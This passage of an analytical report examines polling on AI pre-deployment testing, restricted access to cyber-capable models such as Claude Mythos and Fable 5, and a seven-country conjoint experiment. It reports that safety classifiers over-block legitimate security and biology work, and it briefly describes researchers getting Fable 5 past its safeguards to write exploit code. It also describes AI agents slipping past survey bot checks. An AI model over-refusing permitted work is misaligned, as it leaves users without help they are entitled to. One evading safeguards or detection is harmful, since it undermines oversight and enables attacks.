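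Differences in wording probably explain some of the rest. Verasight gave no arguments against its proposals, while AIPI warned respondents that the bill could slow innovation and give the government too much control. Verasight also described its evaluators as "independent", which makes almost any check more appealing. In the Anthropic survey discussed below, 43% trusted independent experts to make decisions about AI, compared with 20% who trusted the federal government. This preference may help explain why AIPI's question about government experts got the least support.

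The difference in populations is a weaker explanation. AIPI surveyed likely voters, who tend to be older, while Verasight surveyed all adults. But older people were more supportive in both surveys, so an older sample should have raised AIPI's figure, not lowered it. In Verasight's survey, support for independent review rose from 84% among adults under 30 to 94% among those 65 and over. Support varied less by party than by age. Verasight's write-up, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), reports 91% support among Democrats and 87% among Republicans.

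A pollster could separate the effects by randomly giving half the sample a "not sure" option and half the counterarguments. Verasight ran a similar experiment on a proposal to move half of AI companies' stock into a public fund. Half the respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and the other half read that "a Senator" had. Support was 64% with his name and 69% without it. Without such an experiment on pre-deployment testing, it is only probable that undecided respondents account for more of the gap than either the question wording or the population surveyed.

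### Why few people put watchdogs first

The Anthropic Public Record is a survey by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over between 1 November and 11 December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that 71% wanted the government involved in "the development and regulation of AI", though a person might feel differently about development than about regulation.

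Respondents also chose up to three actions they thought would best ensure AI is developed in humanity's interest. The most common choice was holding AI companies legally liable for harm (47%), followed by prioritising safety over growth (44%). Fewer chose independent watchdogs with real power (29%) or slowing AI development for safety (27%).

Like a ranking, this question measures what people prioritise, not what they approve of, so the 29% is compatible with Verasight's 89%. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 people, 890 support independent review and 290 put it among their top three actions. If all 290 are supporters, about a third of supporters consider independent review a priority, and the other 600 support it but prefer three other actions.

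The other options on the list also matter. Someone who wants testing could easily choose "prioritising safety over growth" because testing would serve that goal. Legal liability is closer to a substitute. A company that expects to pay for the damage its model causes has a reason to test the model itself, so a voter could favour liability as a way of getting tests without a new agency. However, liability works only if the company can afford the damages and a court can trace the harm to the model, and both would be doubtful after a major biological attack. Few respondents are likely to have considered this when choosing.

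The percentages also depend on the length of the list. If people chose three actions at random from ten, each would get 30%, while with 15 actions each would get 20%. A watchdog also differs from a pre-deployment test, since it might investigate only after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's survey took place before 2026, when the most advanced models' cyber capabilities became a major public issue, and some people may have changed their priorities since.

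Given the high support figures, a testing law would probably meet little public resistance. But because the share of respondents who prioritized testing was low, voters might not punish politicians who neglect it, especially if those politicians act on liability instead.

### The effective size of the samples

AIPI reports a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points, while a simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of 3.1. The difference comes from weighting, in which the pollster counts members of underrepresented groups more heavily. This makes the result as uncertain as one from a smaller random sample.

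The effective sample size is the number of randomly chosen people who would give the same precision as the weighted sample. Statisticians usually estimate it by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. Suppose half the people in a sample of 100 have a weight of 0.5 and the other half have a weight of 1.5. The weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 125, so the effective size is 100²/125 = 80.

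When a pollster publishes only the margin of error, a reader can work backwards. Solving the margin-of-error formula for n, with a result of 50% and AIPI's margin, gives:

n = 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.042² ≈ 544

AIPI's 1,007 answers are therefore about as precise as 544 answers from a perfect random sample. The weighting was heavy. Only 823 respondents, or 82%, were asked the question for people who had voted in the 2024 presidential election, but voters make up 95% of the weighted sample. The average non-voter's answer thus counted about a quarter as much as the average voter's.

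The same calculation gives about 1,225 for Verasight, which reports a margin of 2.8 points, and roughly 27,000 for Anthropic, which reports 0.6.

This correction doesn't change AIPI's main results, because a margin of 4 points is far smaller than the gap in a result of 65% to 22%. It does matter for comparisons between the parties, because each party has an effective sample of only about 190 people and a margin of about 7 points. AIPI notes that Republicans were more supportive of government testing than Democrats, by 65% to 56%, but with samples this small, that difference could be due to chance. The 16-point rise in Democratic support between that question and the one on the bill is large enough to take seriously.

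### Volunteers and automated answers

All these margins of error assume random sampling. AIPI recruited volunteers from opt-in panels through the supplier Cint Exchange. It gave less weight to people who failed attention checks but did not remove them. YouGov's panel also consists of volunteers, so the very large size of Anthropic's sample doesn't remove any bias in who joins. Verasight recruits its members through random postal addresses, random text messages and online advertising, and removes people who fail its checks.

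AIPI defends its method by citing a 2023 study in which YouGov repeated some of AIPI's questions and got similar results. This suggests that the results don't depend on AIPI's supplier, but both panels are opt-in and could share the same bias. A better check is to compare the results with a panel recruited at random, like the one in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That survey had no question about testing, but in June and July 2026, 68% of its 1,320 adult respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said too much. The general demand for more regulation is therefore not just a product of volunteer panels, although the exact percentages for testing might be.

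Some respondents may be AI agents, programs that can read a web page, click and type on their own. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each fill in the same survey 40 times. The three built entirely from freely available software cost only electricity to run, once the owner had a suitable computer. The most expensive of the others cost $1.81 per survey. Every agent failed at least one of the checks meant to expose it, but no check caught all of them. Google's reCAPTCHA, which Verasight uses, flagged two agents every time and never flagged three others. Verasight also requires members to confirm their identity by text message from an American mobile phone, which makes it harder to create false accounts but would not stop a genuine member from handing the survey to an agent.

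Rilla and colleagues cite earlier estimates that automated answers are rare on most platforms, but warn that the falling cost of automation makes those estimates a poor guide to the future. A small share of automated answers would not change AIPI's conclusions. If 5% of the answers came from agents, support for required review among humans would be 63% instead of 65% if every agent chose it, and 68% if none did.

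The agents were easiest to distinguish from humans when they had to write answers in their own words. None of AIPI's 35 questions asks for a written answer. Adding an open-ended follow-up question about what the tests should look for would also help the pollster detect automated answers.

### Who paid for the surveys

AIPI has an interest in finding high support for regulation. In an earlier press release, *Voters Prefer Candidates Who Want to Regulate AI*, it described a need for an organisation to "gauge and shape public opinion" and said it wanted to press lawmakers to act. This doesn't make its data false, but it is a reason to check the question wording behind its headline figures. The 78% on the report's opening pages comes from the question with the least attractive alternative. To its credit, AIPI published the full wording and the lower figure of 59%.

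Anthropic sells the kind of model that a testing law would cover, but it also proposes mandatory independent testing for frontier models and government power to block or recall dangerous ones. Such rules could protect the public and still favour a large company that can afford to comply. In Verasight's survey, 43% of respondents said that AI companies design their regulatory proposals mainly to benefit themselves, and 9% said mainly to protect the public.

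Anthropic published some unflattering results. The 29% for watchdogs lends little support to its own proposal, and just 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology. Anthropic is more likely to have influenced the findings through the choice of actions on the list than by withholding results. Verasight paid for its own survey and used the write-up to advertise its services to researchers and companies. It benefits from a striking headline, such as near-unanimous agreement between Democrats and Republicans, whichever side the public takes.

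## Restricted access and staged release: opinion on Claude Mythos and later models

Access restriction and staged release were already happening in 2026. Between April and September, Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government all limited who could use some of the most capable models. This gave pollsters a rare chance to ask about real decisions, whereas those who asked about pre-deployment testing were mostly describing laws that did not exist yet. But the questions on access and release were mainly about whom people trusted to make those decisions.

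### From Claude Mythos to GPT-6 Astra

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Attackers could use the model to break into computers, so Anthropic gave access only to 11 partners, among them Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers obtained a similar model.

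On 9 June, Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for the existing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for risky requests. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, or almost anything in biology or chemistry, an older and weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that less than three months before the release, the company had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

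Fable 5 was available to the public for three days. On Friday 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, in or outside the United States, including its own employees. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under export controls, the rules that keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the department had sent the order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

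Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said that much weaker models could do the same. This account comes mainly from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in presenting the problem as minor. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an essay from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, raises the possibility of a political motive, because Anthropic had recently clashed with the administration over the military's use of Claude.

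On 26 June, the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had made security commitments before the controls were lifted, DW reported, citing a letter from the commerce secretary. By the time Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had also added a classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but this classifier also blocked harmless requests from ordinary programmers more often.

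OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In *Safety overview* (2026), it called Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that organisations in the Daybreak access programme got the model first and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get it within days. OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers and planned to extend them later to others doing defensive work.

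### Which steps were restrictions and which were stages

| Date in 2026 | Who decided | Who could use what | Type of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic | Mythos Preview: about 50 chosen organisations | Access restriction |
| 9 June | Anthropic | Fable 5: everyone. Mythos 5: chosen organisations | Access restriction on certain capabilities |
| 12 June | US government | Neither model for foreign nationals; in practice, nobody | Access restriction |
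| 26 June to 1 July | US government and Anthropic | Mythos 5: some US organisations. Then Fable 5: everyone | Restriction lifted in steps |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Astra: Daybreak organisations, then paying customers | Staged release, if OpenAI checked for problems in between |
| 3 September | OpenAI | Astra's advanced cyber capabilities: a group of testers | Access restriction, with wider access planned |

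Anthropic never planned to release Mythos Preview itself to the public, although the April restriction looks in hindsight like the first stage of a staged release. The company hoped to release models of similar ability once it had better safeguards, which it intended to try on a less dangerous model first. A supporter of the April decision could therefore have wanted either a permanent restriction or a short delay.

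The word "stage" can also mislead. Anthropic told subscribers that it would roll out Fable 5 "in stages", but these stages had nothing to do with safety. The company meant that it would include the model in their plans for two weeks, remove it, and restore it when there was enough computing capacity. Astra's stages were only days apart, while OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 took nine months. A few days may be enough to notice that safeguards are failing badly, but hardly enough to study how people misuse a model. Pollsters who ask about staged release should therefore say how long the stages last and what the company checks between them.

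Some restrictions are becoming routine. On 6 October, Anthropic expanded a programme that lets security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models.

### Whom people trusted to judge the model

Verasight's June survey, which ran while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, included a question about the dispute. "If you had to pick," it began, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Respondents could choose from three answers:

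- 30% trusted the US government.
- 14% trusted "the AI company, Anthropic".
- 56% were "not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion".

The published questionnaire does not explain which model this was or what the two sides disagreed about. If respondents saw no explanation either, anyone who had missed the news could hardly have given another answer. Many people probably had missed it, because the suspension seriously disrupted Anthropic's customers but most Americans would not have noticed it. Only 51% of the sample had heard of Claude, and among those who knew at least one AI tool, 9% had used Claude in the past 30 days.

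Verasight accurately reported that twice as many Americans trusted the government as trusted Anthropic, but the comparison covers only the 44% who chose a side. Answers to the survey's general question about who should have the final say in safety disputes give some idea of what the others might think. On that question, 49% chose the government, 19 points more than on the Anthropic question, while support for companies was only one point higher. A fair number of people apparently support government authority in principle but did not know enough to apply that view to Anthropic. Some may also have been willing to let the government decide without trusting its judgement about AI.

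The 30% is a poor estimate of support for the suspension, because Verasight did not ask about it. A person could trust government scientists to test a model and still object to an order that took it away from everyone at a few hours' notice. Respondents also could not choose independent experts, whom Americans trusted much more than the government in Anthropic's survey the previous autumn.

### Who should operate the most advanced systems

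Sargent and colleagues at the research organisation RAND came closer to the subject of access in their survey of March and April 2025, which asked whom people would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. More respondents chose "none of the above" than any other answer. Partnerships had a majority only among those who chose one of the other options.

The researchers treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. Their statistical analysis offers some support for this, because people who thought American leadership in AI was important were more likely to choose each of the other options than "none of the above". That would fit if people with weaker views on AI chose "none of the above". But people who want nobody to operate such systems would also have had to choose it, and they would probably care little about American leadership. A separate "not sure" option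 would have distinguished the two groups.

Each additional point that respondents gave to the importance of monitoring AI, on a ten-point scale, also multiplied their odds of choosing a partnership of several countries over "none of the above" by about 1.23 (e^0.208). A respondent who rated monitoring at 10 therefore had nearly three times the odds (1.23⁵ ≈ 2.8) of making that choice as an otherwise similar respondent who rated it at 5. For private firms the factor was 0.91, so respondents who cared more about monitoring were less inclined to leave the systems to companies.

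RAND chose the words "manage and operate" because the public finds them easier than abstract questions about governance. However, operating a model is different from using it. Anthropic operated Mythos Preview, while Apple and the other partners used it. A respondent who wanted a public-private partnership might have been happy with this arrangement, or might have wanted officials to choose the users. RAND did not ask who should choose the users, which is mostly what an access restriction is about.

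### Whether companies may refuse

In a different dispute with the government in February 2026, the Department of War wanted full access to Claude, and Anthropic objected to terms that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department later labelled the company a "supply chain risk", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*. On 25 February, the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults about the dispute for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank.

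ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) bases its headline on two results. It found that 67% of respondents thought technology companies had a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government wanted to use them differently. Asked to choose between letting AI companies restrict uses and requiring them to give the military full access, 53% chose restriction and 29% full access. Among Republicans, 43% chose restriction.

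The option to restrict uses probably gained support from its examples, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which were both unpopular in the same survey: 54% called AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous, and only 21% wanted the country to deploy AI-controlled weapons. Respondents may have been rejecting these uses more than defending a company's right to decide. They might have answered differently if the company had refused to help a hospital look for security vulnerabilities in its own network. In addition, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute.

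ITIF's results seem to conflict with Verasight's. In February, most people sided with AI companies against the military, and in June, twice as many trusted the government as trusted Anthropic. But in February the company wanted a limit that the government wanted to remove, while in June the government imposed a limit that the company considered unnecessary. People may side with whoever is being more cautious. Verasight reports that Democrats also trusted the government more than Anthropic, despite the Trump administration's part in the dispute, which fits this explanation. However, the questions differed in many other ways, so this is only a plausible reading. A pollster could test it by telling half the sample that a company wants to release a model and the government objects, and the other half the reverse.

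There is little sign that the events of spring 2026 changed what people wanted from the government in general. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed largely the same people in February and March, before the Mythos announcement, and again between 16 June and 19 July. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The survey could detect a change, since opposition to new data centres near people's homes rose by 12 points over the same period. But "too little" is relative to what the government has already done, and it had just set up voluntary model testing and forced a company to withdraw its newest models. People who followed the news could therefore have wanted more regulation than before and still given the same answer.

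### Staged release, identity checks and open weights

Pollsters seem to have hardly asked about staged release. None of Verasight's 17 questions covers it, and neither do Annenberg's questions on AI or the results RAND and ITIF published. These surveys also don't cover vetted access, identity checks or open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Public opinion on these measures is therefore largely unknown, however much the public supports regulation in general.

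Complaints from users are a poor substitute for surveys, because people who complain online about a new model are not a sample of the population, most of whom were not waiting for it. Astra's gradual rollout frustrated so many users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon, TechRadar reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Anthropic also had to apologise in June, after AI researchers discovered in a 319-page safety document that Fable 5 would quietly pass some requests about building advanced AI to a weaker model. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company kept the restriction but agreed to tell users whenever it applied. These episodes suggest that keen users dislike waiting and that hidden limits anger researchers.

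Opinion on identity checks could easily differ from opinion on the restrictions that require them. Anthropic would have had to verify each user's nationality to enforce the June order without shutting everyone out. Someone might want to keep dangerous models from foreign adversaries but refuse to upload a passport to use a chatbot. For business customers who use its most capable models, Anthropic also began keeping data for 30 days to help it detect attacks. In Annenberg's survey, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, so support for vetted access would probably be lower if the question mentioned identity checks and data retention.

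Staged release matters most when the final stage is publishing a model's weights, because that can't be undone. The government was able to have Fable 5 switched off within hours only because the model ran on computers controlled by Anthropic and its business partners. If Anthropic had published the weights, an order to the company would have had no effect on copies that people had already downloaded, and users could have removed the safeguards. Respondents who don't know that an open-weight release is irreversible may regard it as an ordinary product launch. Others may understand this and still favour it, because researchers and poorer countries can adapt an open model to their own needs and run it without sending their data to a company.

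### The case against restriction

The Stimson Center argues that restricting access gives a few companies and government agencies too much power over who benefits from AI. Several of Anthropic's partners were already among the world's largest technology companies. The June order also reminded other countries that the United States can cut off their access at will, which might push them towards Chinese models. This objection is serious, but it applies more to who makes the decisions than to the restriction itself. An independent body could choose the users and hear appeals from those it rejects. Anthropic conceded part of the point when it said a law should make the government's process for blocking releases transparent and fair.

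The restriction may also be good marketing, because calling a model too dangerous to release suggests to investors that it is the most powerful one. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions this suspicion but considers it reasonable to offer a full version to a few organisations and a guarded version to everyone else while security teams prepare. Maintainers of OpenBSD and other affected software fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, which shows that the model could find real flaws, but Anthropic could still have exaggerated how much harm a wider release would do.

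Restriction also has a security downside, because those without access cannot use the model to defend themselves. A small hospital was unlikely to be among the 50 or so organisations that received Mythos Preview. It benefits indirectly when Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw in software it uses, provided that it installs the update, but it gets no help with software written specially for it. Fable 5's classifiers create a similar problem, because they most often interrupt security staff and biologists doing legitimate work. The classifiers interrupt under 5% of sessions on average, but the rate is higher for these users.

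How much a restriction achieves depends on how long it lasts and what people do in the meantime. A Stimson Center essay cites an estimate by the researcher Nathan Lambert that open models are only six to nine months behind the best closed ones. If so, restricting Mythos only postponed the problem, though a six-month delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair their systems. The essay accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, but warns that the government is neglecting those repairs and has proposed cutting $700 million from its main cybersecurity agency.

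Existing questions do not let respondents weigh these arguments. ITIF's forced choice came closest, but it concerned the military's use of AI, and the harm it mentioned was to national security. Verasight asked whether companies propose regulations to protect the public or themselves, but not about restricted models. RAND's question relates to concentrated power but does not mention anyone who would lose access. None of these surveys told respondents that restricting access could leave a hospital less able to defend itself.

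A better question might read:

> A company has built an AI model that finds security flaws in almost any software. Attackers could use it to break into computers, and defenders could use it to fix the flaws first. What should the company do? (A) Let only approved security organisations use it. (B) Let those organisations use it first, then everyone else once outside experts have confirmed that the safeguards work. (C) Let everyone use it now, with safeguards that also block some legitimate requests. (D) Not sure.

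This question separates a lasting restriction from a staged release and from an immediate release with safeguards. The pollster could tell a random half of respondents that most hospitals and schools would not be on the approved list. If that half chose lasting restriction much less often than the other half, support for restriction would depend on people not having thought about who loses access. Another random split could vary whether the company, the government or an independent body approves the organisations, which would show how much of the opposition is to whoever does the approving.

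## Choosing between whole proposals: a conjoint experiment in seven countries

Most of the questions about testing and about Claude Mythos described one fixed arrangement, so they can't show whether someone who rejects government testing objects to the testing or to the government. A conjoint experiment separates the two by randomly varying the features of a policy. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg ran one on AI regulation with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited at least 2,000 people in each country from its online panels.

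### What respondents read and did

In the introduction, respondents read that AI lets machines do things that usually require human intelligence, such as guiding self-driving cars or analysing medical data. They then read about the three features of a regulation: whether it would strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and whether it would apply at the national or international level.

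For each of the three domains, respondents first read a short text on AI's benefits and risks. In the workplace, AI that replaces staff in call centres, warehouses and translation could raise productivity but eliminate jobs. In policing, facial recognition and crime prediction could improve security but threaten privacy and treat some groups unfairly. In warfare, drones and missiles that operate with little or no human oversight could bring military advantages but also arms races and unclear responsibility for deaths.

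Respondents compared three pairs of proposals in each domain, nine pairs in all. One pair might include a national safety regulation developed by the government and an international innovation regulation developed by technology firms. Respondents chose one proposal from each pair, then rated both from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support").

The harms in these texts come from AI that employers, police forces and armies already use. None of the texts mentions a cyberattack, a biological weapon or an AI system that escapes human control, so probably few respondents were thinking of frontier models.

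The wording may also have favoured safety, because that option mentions people and harm while "technological innovation" is abstract. Lundgren and Tallberg tried to offset this by naming the benefits of AI before each set of choices. But respondents may still not have known what a regulation to strengthen innovation would do. "Safety" is also vague. In the workplace, it could mean protection from dismissal or from injury by a robot.

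### How to read a marginal mean

The marginal mean for safety is the percentage of safety proposals that respondents chose. The average over all proposals is always 50%, because respondents choose one from each pair. In this experiment, the marginal mean was about 56% for safety and 44% for innovation, a gap of 12 percentage points.

These figures understate how often safety beat innovation. Some pairs contained two safety proposals, so one won and the other lost regardless of what the respondent thought of safety. If the computer had drawn every feature independently, half the pairs would have shared a purpose, and safety would have won about 62% of the pairs that set it against innovation. But the survey software never showed two identical proposals. The three features give eight possible regulations and therefore 64 ordered pairs. Excluding the 8 identical pairs leaves 56, of which 24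 (43%) share a purpose.

Suppose respondents see 700 pairs. About 300 share a purpose (150 pairs with two safety proposals and 150 with two innovation proposals), and 400 set safety against innovation. Respondents must choose one proposal from each pair, so in the 150 safety-only pairs they choose 150 safety proposals and reject 150. If they also choose safety in 244 of the 400 mixed pairs, they have chosen 394 of the 700 safety proposals, which gives the marginal mean of 56%. That marginal mean therefore corresponds to choosing safety in 61% of the mixed pairs.

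The marginal means for government and firms differed by only about 3 points, as did those for international and national regulation. By the same calculation, government and international proposals each won between 52% and 53% of direct contests. With over 128,000 choices, Lundgren and Tallberg could distinguish these results from chance, but they are still close to 50%. Respondents also chose the first proposal listed 55.8% of the time, so being listed first helped a proposal more than having the government in charge. This doesn't bias the comparison between features, since each appeared equally often in both positions, but it suggests that many choices did not reflect firm preferences.

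A win rate of 61% also doesn't mean that 61% of people prefer safety. The result would be the same if 22% of respondents always chose safety and everyone else chose at random. A marginal mean can't distinguish these possibilities, but the individual answers could help, because each respondent saw about five pairs that differed in purpose.

Inattention affected the results less than the number of failed attention checks suggests. About 39% of respondents, and 53% of those in India, failed a check that told them to ignore a question about their news sources and select only "Radio" and "TikTok". If everyone who failed had answered at random, removing them would have widened the safety gap from 12 points to about 20. Lundgren and Tallberg found only slightly stronger preferences among those who passed, so many of those who failed must have read the proposals.

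The choices were necessary because the ratings differed little between regulations. Lundgren and Tallberg estimate that all eight had average ratings between about 4.5 and 4.8, where 4 is neutral and 5 is "somewhat support". From the ratings alone, the public would seem mildly in favour of everything. When respondents chose between regulations, the estimated probability of selection ranged from 41% for the least popular (innovation, technology firms, national) to 59% for the most popular (safety, government, international).

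Lundgren and Tallberg say the least popular combination resembles the American approach and conclude that current policies are "misaligned" with what citizens want. Their data support a milder conclusion. People preferred other combinations, but they still chose this one about four times in ten and rated it slightly above neutral.

### Work, policing and war

The three domains are the closest the experiment comes to varying the threat scenario. Safety led innovation by 12 points in both the workplace and policing, and by 14 in warfare, so people gave safety nearly the same priority whether the danger was losing a job or being killed by a drone.

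Preferences about who should regulate, and at what level, varied more. Respondents favored regulation by government over regulation by technology firms by 5 points in policing and 3 in warfare, but in the workplace the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. They favored international over national regulation by 5 points in warfare and by about 2 in the other domains. These differences make sense because employers run most workplace AI and weapons cross borders.

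Lundgren and Tallberg checked whether earlier answers influenced later ones by comparing the domain each person saw first with the second and third. The preference for safety did not differ significantly, but the preference for government was 4 points stronger in the second domain and 3 points stronger in the third than in the first. The preference for government averaged only about 3 points across all positions, which implies that it was roughly half a point in the first domain.

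People may have looked mainly at a proposal's purpose at first and considered its other features only with practice. They may also have formed an opinion on who should regulate AI as they answered. Either way, the overall result may overstate how much someone reacting to a single story about AI cares whether governments or companies write the rules.

### Differences between countries

The table gives the difference between marginal means in percentage points. A minus sign means respondents preferred the second option, and an asterisk marks a difference too small to distinguish reliably from zero.

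| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The conjoint shows differences that a simpler question misses, most clearly in China. Before making their choices, respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation. The Chinese average was the highest of the seven countries, at 5.6 out of 7, and the British average was 5.5. But British respondents chose safety over innovation in about 69% of direct contests, while Chinese respondents did so in about 51%. Chinese respondents also cared much more about having the government in charge, and they were the only ones to prefer national regulation.

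Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may place more value on technology-driven growth. Chinese respondents were also the most likely to see AI as an opportunity. Some may also have been reluctant to favor companies or foreign institutions over their own government, even in an anonymous survey.

Americans clearly preferred safety but showed no overall preference between national and international regulation. This could mean that most do not care about the level, or that supporters and opponents of international rules cancelled each other out. Respondents in Brazil slightly preferred technology firms to the government, mainly for workplace rules. Lundgren and Tallberg point to research showing that people favour private alternatives where the state is less able to govern complex technologies.

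Lundgren and Tallberg state that citizens put safety first in all seven countries, which is a little too strong for China and India. In both countries, the estimated difference favours safety but falls just short of statistical significance. Both differences become significant without the survey weights. Only 5% of the Indian respondents had a low level of education, so Dynata compensated by giving some people 17 times the average weight. Based on the published weights, the 2,060 Indian respondents provide about as much information as a perfect random sample of 310 people. The figure for South Africa is similar.

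### The role of perceived risk

At the start of the survey, respondents placed AI on a scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Those on the risk side preferred safety over innovation by a much larger margin than those on the opportunity side. People who found the consequences of AI unpredictable also preferred safety more strongly, as did those who expected AI to affect them badly in the domain in question. Left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar preferences.

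Knowledge made little difference to the preference for safety. About 23% of respondents correctly answered three factual questions, which asked them to identify an application of AI, an AI company (Anthropic) and a feared consequence of AI (deepfakes). They preferred safety about as strongly as everyone else, though they supported government regulation more strongly. Social position made more difference. The preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker among respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs than among those with none of these characteristics. An official who judges public opinion by talking to colleagues could therefore easily underestimate the demand for safety.

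Perceived risk mattered a lot, while switching from the workplace to warfare mattered little. These results are compatible because the first compares different people and the second compares the same people in different situations. Someone who generally distrusts AI may choose safety in every domain, and an enthusiast may choose innovation in every one. The comparison between people doesn't show that frightening news would change anyone's preference, because Lundgren and Tallberg did not assign levels of perceived risk at random. Cautious people may both see more risk in AI and prefer safety in any regulation.

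### What a conjoint on testing, access and release would need

Lundgren and Tallberg asked about the goal of regulation but not the means, so someone who chose a safety regulation might have wanted compulsory testing, a ban on certain uses or compensation for victims. The proposals did not include pre-deployment testing, access restrictions or staged release. Capability did not vary, so the results can't show whether people would want different rules for a more powerful system. Respondents also did not learn what they would give up for safety, such as how long they would wait for a useful product.

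Other conjoint experiments cover parts of this gap. Ehret (2022), in *Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology*, varied the AI system and kept the rule fixed. In 2019, he showed 932 people in Germany, Britain, India, Chile and China pairs of algorithms and asked which one the authorities should prohibit. The algorithms differed in seven ways, including how many jobs they threatened, whether they discriminated and how well people could understand them. Both the economic and the ethical features strongly affected the choices. However, respondents had to ban one algorithm from each pair even if they would have allowed both, and none of the features concerned an AI system's general capability.

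*Multidimensional Preference for Technology Risk Regulation* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2024) reports an experiment on rules for self-driving cars. About 3,500 people in the United States, Japan and Germany compared sets of rules that differed in six respects, including product safety, official oversight and legal liability. In all three countries, people preferred stricter safety rules and more legal responsibility for manufacturers. The preference for manufacturer responsibility is consistent with the popularity of liability in Anthropic's survey, but the public can picture a car crash much more easily than an attack with an AI-designed weapon.

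*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, reports an experiment that varied the harm itself, with 45,135 respondents in six countries in mid-2024. The experiment compared international agreements that differed in how many countries took part, who led the drafting, how the rules would be enforced and which problem they addressed. Agreements on personal data were the most popular, although respondents most often named autonomous weapons and job losses as their main concerns when asked directly. Gallego and colleagues suggest that people may expect governance to be more effective at protecting data. If so, making a threat scenario more frightening won't necessarily increase support for a rule, because people also have to believe that the rule would work.

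None of these experiments combines capability with the three measures. The following design is an invented illustration of one that would:

| Feature | Options |
|---|---|
| What the AI can do | As much as today's chatbots; as much as human specialists in most fields; far more than any human |
| Testing before release | No requirement; by the company; by an independent body that can block release |
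| Who may use it | Anyone; only approved users |
| Release schedule | Everyone allowed to use it gets it at once; successively larger groups get it, with a check between steps |

There are 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 combinations. Both proposals in a pair should concern the same AI, because if one concerned a chatbot and the other a superhuman system, respondents might choose the AI they would rather live with. That leaves 12 sets of rules to compare at each capability level. The researcher could then see whether independent testing's lead over no requirement grows as the AI becomes more capable, and whether approved access gains or loses support at the same time.

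Each respondent could compare three pairs at each capability level, in random order. The order effects in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment are a good reason to separately analyse the first level each respondent sees. Judging by the precision of their American results, about 2,000 respondents could measure how much one testing rule's lead changes between two capability levels, with a margin of error of about 4 points. A sample of that size would detect a large change but could easily miss a small one, and analysing the first level alone would require many more people.

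The design still omits the proposals' drawbacks, such as a delay before release. Adding delay as a fifth feature, with two levels such as none and six months, would double the number of combinations to 72. People might then choose independent testing less often, or they might accept the delay for a superhuman system but not for a chatbot.

### Trade-offs in Fathom's survey

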